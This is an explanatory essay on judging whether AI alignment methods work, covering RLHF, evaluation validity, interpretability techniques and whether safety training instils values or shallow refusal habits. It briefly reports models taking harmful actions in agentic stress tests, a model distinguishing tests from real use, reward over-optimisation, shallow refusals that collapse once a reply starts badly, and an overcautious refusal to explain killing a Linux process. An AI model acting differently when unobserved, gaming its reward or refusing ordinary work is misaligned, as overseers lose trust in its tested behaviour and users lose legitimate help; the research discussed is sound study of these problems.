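# Working and understood: judging what a successful AI alignment method shows

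## What it means for an alignment method to work

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. An alignment method is a procedure meant to achieve this or to check whether a system does it. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and inspecting a model's internal activity with a tool such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers usually show that a method works by testing a system with and without it and comparing the scores. Many then speak as if they also knew why it works, but the comparison alone doesn't show that they do. Knowing why is important because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet.

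### From predicting text to answering questions

Most current alignment methods act on language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and adjusts a neural network so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

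That further training is called fine-tuning. In its simplest form, the developer keeps the next-token objective and changes the data, so that the model trains on requests paired with good replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that pretraining is not enough because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The model it describes, OpenAI's InstructGPT, was the forerunner of ChatGPT.

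Fine-tuning can change what a model tends to do while leaving much of its capability intact. A model that has stopped explaining how to pick a lock may still have everything it needs to do so.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-documented alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define. Most people can say which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful and harmless reply.

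Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that about 40 contractors had helped write. For each prompt, a rater then ranked four to nine replies from the model. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

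$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. If $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

A reward model's loss on a pair of replies is 0.13 if it scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scale has no natural zero and no value on it means "safe". A score of 3 means only that the model ranks a reply above one that scores 2 for the same prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose choices were not used in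 training, the models predicted 69.6% of those raters' preferences, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on.

In the last step the language model generates replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the objective is

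$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over the prompts in the training set $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each reply has become, taken over replies the new model generates. A reply that is now ten times as likely as before adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered its scores on some reading and translation tests.

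The penalty is there because the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. With enough optimisation, the proxy and the real goal diverge. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their comparison data in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a language model against only one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert considers such over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

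RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It is still a good example because its algorithm is fully public. The objective specifies exactly what the training rewards, but not what the model learns in the course of earning more reward. Lambert remarks that reinforcement learning tends to smooth a model's rough edges and that the exact reason "is not well-known in the literature". So we can have a complete description of the algorithm and still know almost nothing about the mechanism, meaning the causal process, in the training or inside the model, by which the method produces its effect.

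### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a fixed set of test situations with a rule for scoring a model's behaviour in them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides such tests into a task and a metric, which together represent some phenomenon and support a claim about it. In GSM8K, a well-known test, the task is to answer school mathematics problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A score is informative only to the extent that the task and metric represent the phenomenon, a property psychologists call construct validity.

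In alignment, the link between a test and what it is meant to measure is often weak. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and singled out alignment as an area where tests often target things with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness". Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated InstructGPT. They first asked raters whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the reply. They replaced it with narrower proxies, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on one public toxicity test when prompted to be respectful, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias, so whether it counts as less harmful depends on the test.

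*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's idea that we need to validate the inference someone draws from a test score rather than the test itself. The same score can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all.

### Four claims from one result

Take an invented case. A developer runs RLHF on a chatbot, with comparisons in which raters marked down harmful replies. Before and after, staff send it the same 1,000 requests for help with something dangerous, all short and all in English, and graders apply a written rule to the answers. Harmful replies fall from 80 to 10, or from 8% to 1%. The developer announces that the training has taught the model to avoid causing harm. People might take this result to support any of four claims:

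1. The score improved on this evaluation.
2. Behaviour improved on inputs unlike the ones in it, such as requests in other languages or long tasks in which the model operates software.
3. Behaviour improved for the reason given: the model now avoids causing harm.
4. The improvement will last in more capable models that get the same training.

The developer has measured only claim 1. If the 1,000 requests are a fair sample of their kind, the usual 95% intervals run from about 6.5% to 9.8% before training and from 0.5% to 1.8% after it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. (Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.) "Measured success" is the right name for the result, provided the phrase means only a better score on a stated evaluation.

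Claim 2 is about generalisation, whether a behaviour learned in training holds on inputs unlike those trained on. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, distinguish a technical sense of the word, doing well on test items of the same sort as the training items, from a looser one, carrying over to different populations or to the real world. A model can succeed in the technical sense and fail badly in the looser one. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets from instructions with compass directions and then faced instructions with "left" and "right". Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the compass version but cut accuracy on the left/right version from 80.8% to 1.3%. Reinforcement learning raised left/right accuracy from the same 80.8% to 91.8%, a difference between the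 methods that the compass scores alone would not have revealed.

Training sometimes generalises well beyond its data. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Safety training has a more mixed record. *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, tested models in scenarios that left them no acceptable way to reach their goals, and found that existing safety training did not reliably prevent harmful actions. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how often models act harmfully in ordinary use, but they do show that a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so as an agent under pressure. Behaviour in tests may also differ from behaviour in real use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report that accompanies the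 model, gives it better scores than the previous model on resistance to misuse and on risky behaviour the model starts by itself. It also reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic had seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but a model that can tell the two apart could in principle behave differently in real use, and the difference would not show in its test scores.

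A developer can make partial progress on claim 2 by testing more kinds of input. But each new test establishes claim 1 only for the kind of input tested, and some kinds always remain untested.

Claim 3 needs a different sort of evidence, because several explanations fit the fall from 8% to 1%. The model may have learned to refuse whenever certain words appear. Lambert recalls a chat model from 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, on the ground that harming processes is unethical. A chatbot that refused every request would score 0% on the developer's evaluation and beat the trained one. Or the reinforcement learning may have done little, and the drop came from a change made to the data or the settings at the same time. Training a second copy without RLHF, with everything else equal, would show whether RLHF caused the drop, but not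 how. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about trials of AI assistance: even a well-run trial leaves the mechanism unknown unless the researchers test it directly. It is reasonable to hold alignment results to that standard. The criteria for the best validity rating in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) include testing and ruling out alternative explanations, such as memorisation or plain obedience to instructions, or at least addressing them.

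Claim 4 concerns models that may not exist yet. A developer can look for a trend across existing models, but trends can be uneven. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes. On a test of truthfulness, the two larger models did better than GPT-3 models of the same size, but the smallest did slightly worse. A developer who had tried the method only on the smallest model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two. Greater capability may also change the conditions under which the method worked. For example, remarks about probably being in a test appeared significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models.

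The common mistake is to infer claims 3 and 4 from claim 1, and people rarely notice they are making an inference. Someone reports that harmful replies fell from 8% to 1%, the next person writes that RLHF teaches models to avoid harm, and a third concludes that more capable models will avoid it even better. That forecast depends on the developer's explanation that the model learned to avoid harm. If the explanation were established, it would give some grounds for the forecast, because understanding a method means knowing enough about its mechanism to predict when it will work, when it will fail and what changing it will do. But a model that had merely learned to refuse at certain words would have shown the same fall, so the result gives little reason to prefer one explanation to the other. The two explanations lead to very different expectations about the next model.

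Machine learning faced this criticism before alignment research did. In a 2017 talk, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared their field to alchemy, and in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) they called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort" and asked for controlled experiments that explain why methods work. Lipton and Steinhardt added that papers often present speculation as explanation, which later authors repeat as fact. Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, objected that in the history of technology, inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. This is a good argument for building and using methods that nobody yet understands, but not for describing them as understood.

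## Deciding what would count as understanding why a method works

Someone who looks for an explanation after seeing a good result can nearly always find one that fits. A developer who likes the idea that the chatbot learned to avoid harm, rather than to refuse requests containing certain words, can keep collecting facts that agree with it. It is safer to decide what would count as an explanation before judging the evidence, and three accounts from the philosophy of science help with that.

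### Three philosophical accounts

On James Woodward's account, C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, and the standard example is a randomised experiment. To explain E, we also need to be able to work out how E would have differed under other values of C or, as Woodward (1997) puts it, to answer "what if things had been different questions".

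The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates what belongs in an explanation with the electric field around a long charged wire. Coulomb's law explains the field's strength, and also gives it if someone bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a sheet. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field. Similarly, birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them. Parts of an alignment method can be irrelevant in the same way. If a developer adds a written safety policy along with new training data, and harmful replies would have fallen just as far without the policy, the policy doesn't help explain the drop, even if it looks sensible.

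Woodward's account also covers the range of conditions under which an explanation holds. Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to its extension, is correct until someone stretches the spring too far. RLHF has a similar limit, the point at which over-optimisation sets in. A developer who knows that RLHF reduces harmful replies but doesn't know where that limit is resembles someone who knows Hooke's law but not how far a spring can stretch before the law fails.

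For Henk de Regt, understanding is a person's skill in using a theory to anticipate results without working everything out. A developer with this skill can do more than recite the training objective. They could say roughly, before running the experiment, how doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model would affect refusals.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. People usually blame opacity, since nobody can follow the network's calculations in detail, but Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque and finds that they give different amounts of understanding. The one that gives the most spots melanoma in pictures of moles, and doctors already have good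 evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous. Another predicts diseases from medical records, partly, it seems, by picking up on which tests a doctor chose to order. The one that gives the least told gay from straight men in pairs of faces 91% of the time, given five photographs of each man. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also picked up on grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures.

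This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to alignment, where the network itself is the thing to explain. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works. Alignment researchers also face another form of the link problem, because they often study a stand-in, such as a smaller model or a simplified algorithm, and infer from it what the large model does. They need evidence that the stand-in shares the large model's mechanism. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions how much of an obstacle link uncertainty is. But the demand for evidence seems hard to drop when making safety decisions. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes call for both stronger outside validation and more transparency about the model's internals.

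### Four tests to write down in advance

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of the mechanisms behind them to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition and the philosophical accounts together suggest four tests for anyone who claims to know why an alignment method works.

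The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it predicts a new result beforehand. If the chatbot learned to avoid harm, it should refuse dangerous requests that contain no alarming words and answer harmless ones that do. If it learned to react to words, it should do the reverse. Suppose the chatbot has a 90% chance of refusing most of the dangerous requests without alarming words if it learned to avoid harm, and a 10% chance if it learned to react to words. Seeing those refusals then multiplies the odds in favour of harm avoidance by nine. The original fall in harmful replies does not change the odds, because both explanations predict it.

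A developer should also be able to name the conditions under which the method will fail, such as long conversations, languages missing from the comparisons or too much optimisation. A developer who can't name any probably doesn't have an explanation yet.

A good account of why a method works should also explain its known failures. For example, an account of why InstructGPT's training improved truthfulness should explain, without a special exception, why it didn't for the smallest model. Explaining a known failure is weaker evidence for an account than correctly predicting a new result, because whoever writes the account already knows the answer.

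The last test is to build a variant that works better for the stated reason. If the chatbot refuses because of certain words, needless refusals should fall when the developer adds comparisons in which those words appear in harmless requests and the helpful reply wins. The developer needs a control, such as a second model that gets the same number of extra ordinary comparisons, because the improvement could otherwise come from the extra data alone.

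Researchers can build a better variant of a network without understanding the original. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 internal units do. Several of these keep track of the largest number so far with one number left out. The researchers used that idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 units, most of the original's units have no known counterpart in it, and ARC still counts the original as not understood.

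### Levels and degrees

An explanation can be correct and still answer only part of what someone wants to know. The table gives five hypothetical answers to why the chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and all five could be true at once. Here, a representation is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, and a circuit is a group of connected components that carry out a computation together.

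| Level | A possible explanation of the refusal | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Raters usually preferred a refusal when the request contained "kill" | Balance those examples and train again |
| Behaviour | The model refuses requests with violent words, whatever they mean | Change the word and keep the meaning, then do the opposite |
| Internal representation | The model represents the request as one about hurting someone | Alter the representation and see whether the refusal goes away |
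| Circuit | Certain components detect the word and make a refusal more probable | Disable them, or give them their activity from another request |
| Theory of learning | Training finds a word cue before a cue about intent, because the word is easier to learn | Predict from the data which cue a new model will pick up |

Sharkey and colleagues mention real cases from outside alignment. Some image models recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which reflects the training pictures as much as the model. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to do addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a method that represents numbers as waves.

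The level of explanation that matters depends on the claim. Knowing the circuit may be enough to predict how the present model will respond to an odd request. Predicting how the next model will behave requires some idea of why training produced that circuit, since another training run might produce a different one.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell membrane but did not describe the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver regards the model as only a "mechanism sketch" for that reason, while others hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. For alignment, a workable answer is Woodward's test, by which a detail belongs in the explanation if changing it would change the behaviour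 in question. By that standard, understanding comes in degrees, because someone may be able to answer many what-if questions about a method but not others. Several groups have tried to measure the degree of understanding.

### Better explanations as shorter proofs

One proposal is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof that the model performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers from different random starting points. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. On average, they are right 99.92% of the time.

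The researchers analyzed one of these networks and found a simple mechanism. The network's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1, so 43 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 40. The network then copies what it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on all 151 networks confirmed the same pattern.

A proof in this setting establishes a lower bound $b$ on the accuracy of a network $M$:

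$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[f(x, M(x))\big] \ge b$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A computation on the network's weights produces $b$, and a separate argument guarantees that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. The amount of computation measures the length of the proof.

Anyone can prove the exact accuracy without understanding the network by running all $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million. Knowing the mechanism makes most of that work unnecessary. For example, because order hardly matters, checking sequences with at most three different numbers and allowing for the worst ordering is enough. The last column below measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof still treats as unknown.

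| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Separate the network's parts and ignore order | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use more of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof's guarantee is much weaker because the explanation behind it is not quite faithful to the network. A proof has to use the worst possible values for whatever its explanation leaves out. The omitted parts are small in the real network, but the worst cases add up across components. Two of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, when guessing would achieve 1.6%.

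A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* treats this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

The method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) can be applied to explanations however researchers reached them. It needs a formal definition of success, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "a harmless reply". For most alignment methods, the proofs therefore currently serve as an example of what good understanding would achieve.

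### Estimates deduced from structure

ARC asks for an estimate, whereas Gross and colleagues ask for a proof. The usual way to find out how often a model does something terrible is to run it on random inputs and count, but this is hopeless if the event is rare enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which knowing the model's structure helps. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together, each has a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this, while measuring the conditions separately takes about three million. The estimate relies heavily on independence, since the true probability would be a trillion times higher if the three conditions always occurred together.

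ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi$ an explanation of it that is not much longer than the network itself. An estimator $G$ may use about as much computing time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

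The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, which is 10,000 samples if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The input has two parts, $x$ and a randomly chosen context $c$. Including the context means the same explanation has to work for a range of questions, much as Woodward would require. Otherwise the explanation could just be the answer written down.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 that were checked, but the only available structural argument suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$, because no available argument implies that the other outputs are similar. This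 is a much stricter standard than anyone applies to an ordinary evaluation.

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use them to answer the what-if questions. That could satisfy Woodward but hardly De Regt, who treats understanding as a skill that somebody has.

So far the approach works on small or untrained networks. The smallest network that ARC analyses in *AlgZoo* has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers used its weights to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They also count "surprise", the number of bits of coincidence that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. They consider a network fully understood if the surprise is no more than the number of bits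 training needed to select the network. The total here is about 40 bits, which plausibly meets that criterion. They "more-or-less" understand a network with 32 parameters, but have no adequate estimate for the one with 432.

The results are better for larger networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that passes summary statistics, such as means and correlations, from layer to layer without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Its advantage was even larger for rare outputs. But the method relies on the weights being random, and ARC acknowledges that it breaks down as networks get deeper. The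 work has not yet been done for trained networks, the only kind an alignment method produces. An ARC researcher, writing for himself, says that nobody has yet turned the idea of a model doing well "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm, then intervenes on the network's internal states to check whether they behave like the algorithm's variables.

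A network should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A possible algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person. To test whether the network works this way, the researcher runs it on this sentence and on one in which the giver is named first. They then replace the part of the network's internal state that supposedly holds the variable in the original run with its value from the other run. If the network works like the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

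The part that holds the variable is hard to find because networks seldom keep one concept in one unit. Researchers therefore fit a map that re-expresses the internal state in new coordinates, and they make the swap in those coordinates. The map is usually linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and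 colleagues consider these reasonable for most practical cases, though some can fail. The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can produce the desired answers from any layer that preserves the whole input.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the chatbot question in this way. Looking inside the chatbot would be useful when two explanations predict the same replies on the inputs tested, but in exactly that case an unrestricted map could make both explanations fit perfectly.

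In experiments, the problem extended beyond what the theorem covers. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing.

The obvious fix is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may do a little of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the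 intuition that favours linear maps, and recommend deciding case by case.

Testing the map on new inputs also helps, provided they are different enough. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when the researchers fitted them using one set of names and tested them on another. A developer who wants to use causal abstraction can therefore choose the form of the map in advance, hold back inputs of a different kind for testing, and fit the same map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy matches the algorithm just as well, the match is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

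## Separating fewer harmful outputs from better values

In the invented case, RLHF cut a chatbot's harmful replies from 8% to 1%. People often read a drop like this as progress on giving a model good values. Here, a model has good values if it steers away from harm in all sorts of situations, including ones where its training never rewarded it for doing so. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critical essay in The Gradient, argues that preference training only addresses how to make a chatbot that "sounds good". Whether that criticism is fair depends on why the harmful replies became rarer.

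### Four explanations for one drop

At least four explanations fit:

- The training changed the model's goals, and it now tries to avoid causing harm.
- The model learned a habit of refusing, which certain topics or wordings set off.
- The model learned to play a character in chat settings, a polite assistant who turns down dangerous requests, and it can still play others.
- The model learned to produce whatever raters approve of, and the raters disapproved of harmful replies.

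These can overlap. A model could refuse some requests out of habit and others because of the character it plays.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the character explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, because predicting human text requires simulating the people in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. The rater explanation dates from around the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that RLHF in practice aligns a model with whatever its paid raters reward. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the related argument that RLHF hides problems.

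Bayes' theorem shows why the drop can't choose among the explanations. Suppose for simplicity that only changed goals and a refusing habit are possible, that each starts at 50%, and that each predicts the drop with probability 0.9. After the drop, the probability of changed goals is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Nothing has moved, and another thousand requests of the same kind wouldn't help. Now suppose the developer finds a test that the model should pass with probability 0.8 if its goals changed and 0.2 if it only has the habit. If the model passes, the probability of changed goals becomes

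$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

If it fails, the probability falls to 20%.

One good test achieves less when all four explanations are possible. Suppose each starts at 25%, and the model should pass a test with probability 0.2 if it has a refusing habit and 0.8 on any other explanation. A pass cuts the probability of a refusing habit to about 8%, but raises that of changed goals only to 31%, because the character and rater explanations gain just as much. Showing that a model doesn't merely react to words is therefore only a little progress towards showing that it has good values.

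### How deep the refusals go

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence for a refusing habit. It compares two small chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models they were trained from. Each model received 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The chat models nearly always refused, and opened with one of a few stock phrases about 96% of the time. The base models gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma).

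The researchers then made the base models begin every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, although these models had received no safety training. When a reply opens with a refusal, the most likely continuation is more refusal. Training could therefore achieve a nearly perfect safety score by changing little more than the first few words of a model's replies.

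To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and measured, token by token, how much the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They suggest this is because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a reply that starts badly, so it has no chance to learn from the reward how to recover from one. When a reply did begin without a refusal, the chat models' safety declined quickly, and in the worst conditions they produced harmful content more than half the time.

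A model whose goal was to avoid harm should be able to stop partway through a reply, so this failure counts against changed goals in these two models. But it doesn't favor the habit explanation over the character explanation, which predicts much the same failure, since a character who has already started to comply is probably the sort who complies.

Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start badly and then turn into refusals. The effect of the training reached further into the reply, and the model often became more robust. Their explanation passes one of the tests of understanding set out earlier, because they used it to build a better variant.

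Newer work suggests that shallow safety training is avoidable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on data in a planned order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that a reply was harmful, even if the model didn't act on that information, and the signal became clearer as the reply went on. A survey of this literature, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cautions that the evidence does not establish that later training changes only style.

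### What preference training does to toxicity

If training had replaced a model's goals, one might expect large changes inside it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such changes in GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. They trained it on toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF that uses pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

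Each neuron in the layers Lee and colleagues studied adds a fixed vector to the network's running state, in proportion to how active the neuron is. Some of these vectors make offensive words more likely. They identified the 128 vectors most closely aligned with the direction of toxicity and found that DPO had left them practically unchanged. The neurons were less active because many tiny changes elsewhere moved the network's state away from the region that triggers them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it, and showed that the toxic text was easy to bring back.

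In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, (2024) tested this account in four models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, this change should have reproduced most of it.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
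|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

GPT-2's starting score differs from the one in the earlier study because Yang and colleagues used a different toxicity classifier. The toxic neurons explained 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across a great many neurons, including some whose vectors point away from toxicity and had become more active. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful shifts into four groups, one of which the earlier study had considered. Changing all four together did better than DPO in two of the models and slightly worse in the other two.

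So the first study correctly found that the toxic neurons became less active, but it overstated how much this reduced toxic output. Even for GPT-2, an explanation based on that observation alone would be simple and testable but mostly wrong.

Neither study rules out that the model's goals changed. A model could still be able to produce toxic text but have no inclination to, just as polite people know how to swear but choose not to. But the studies show that small, scattered adjustments are enough to reduce toxic text, so the reduction gives no reason to think that anything as substantial as a new goal caused it.

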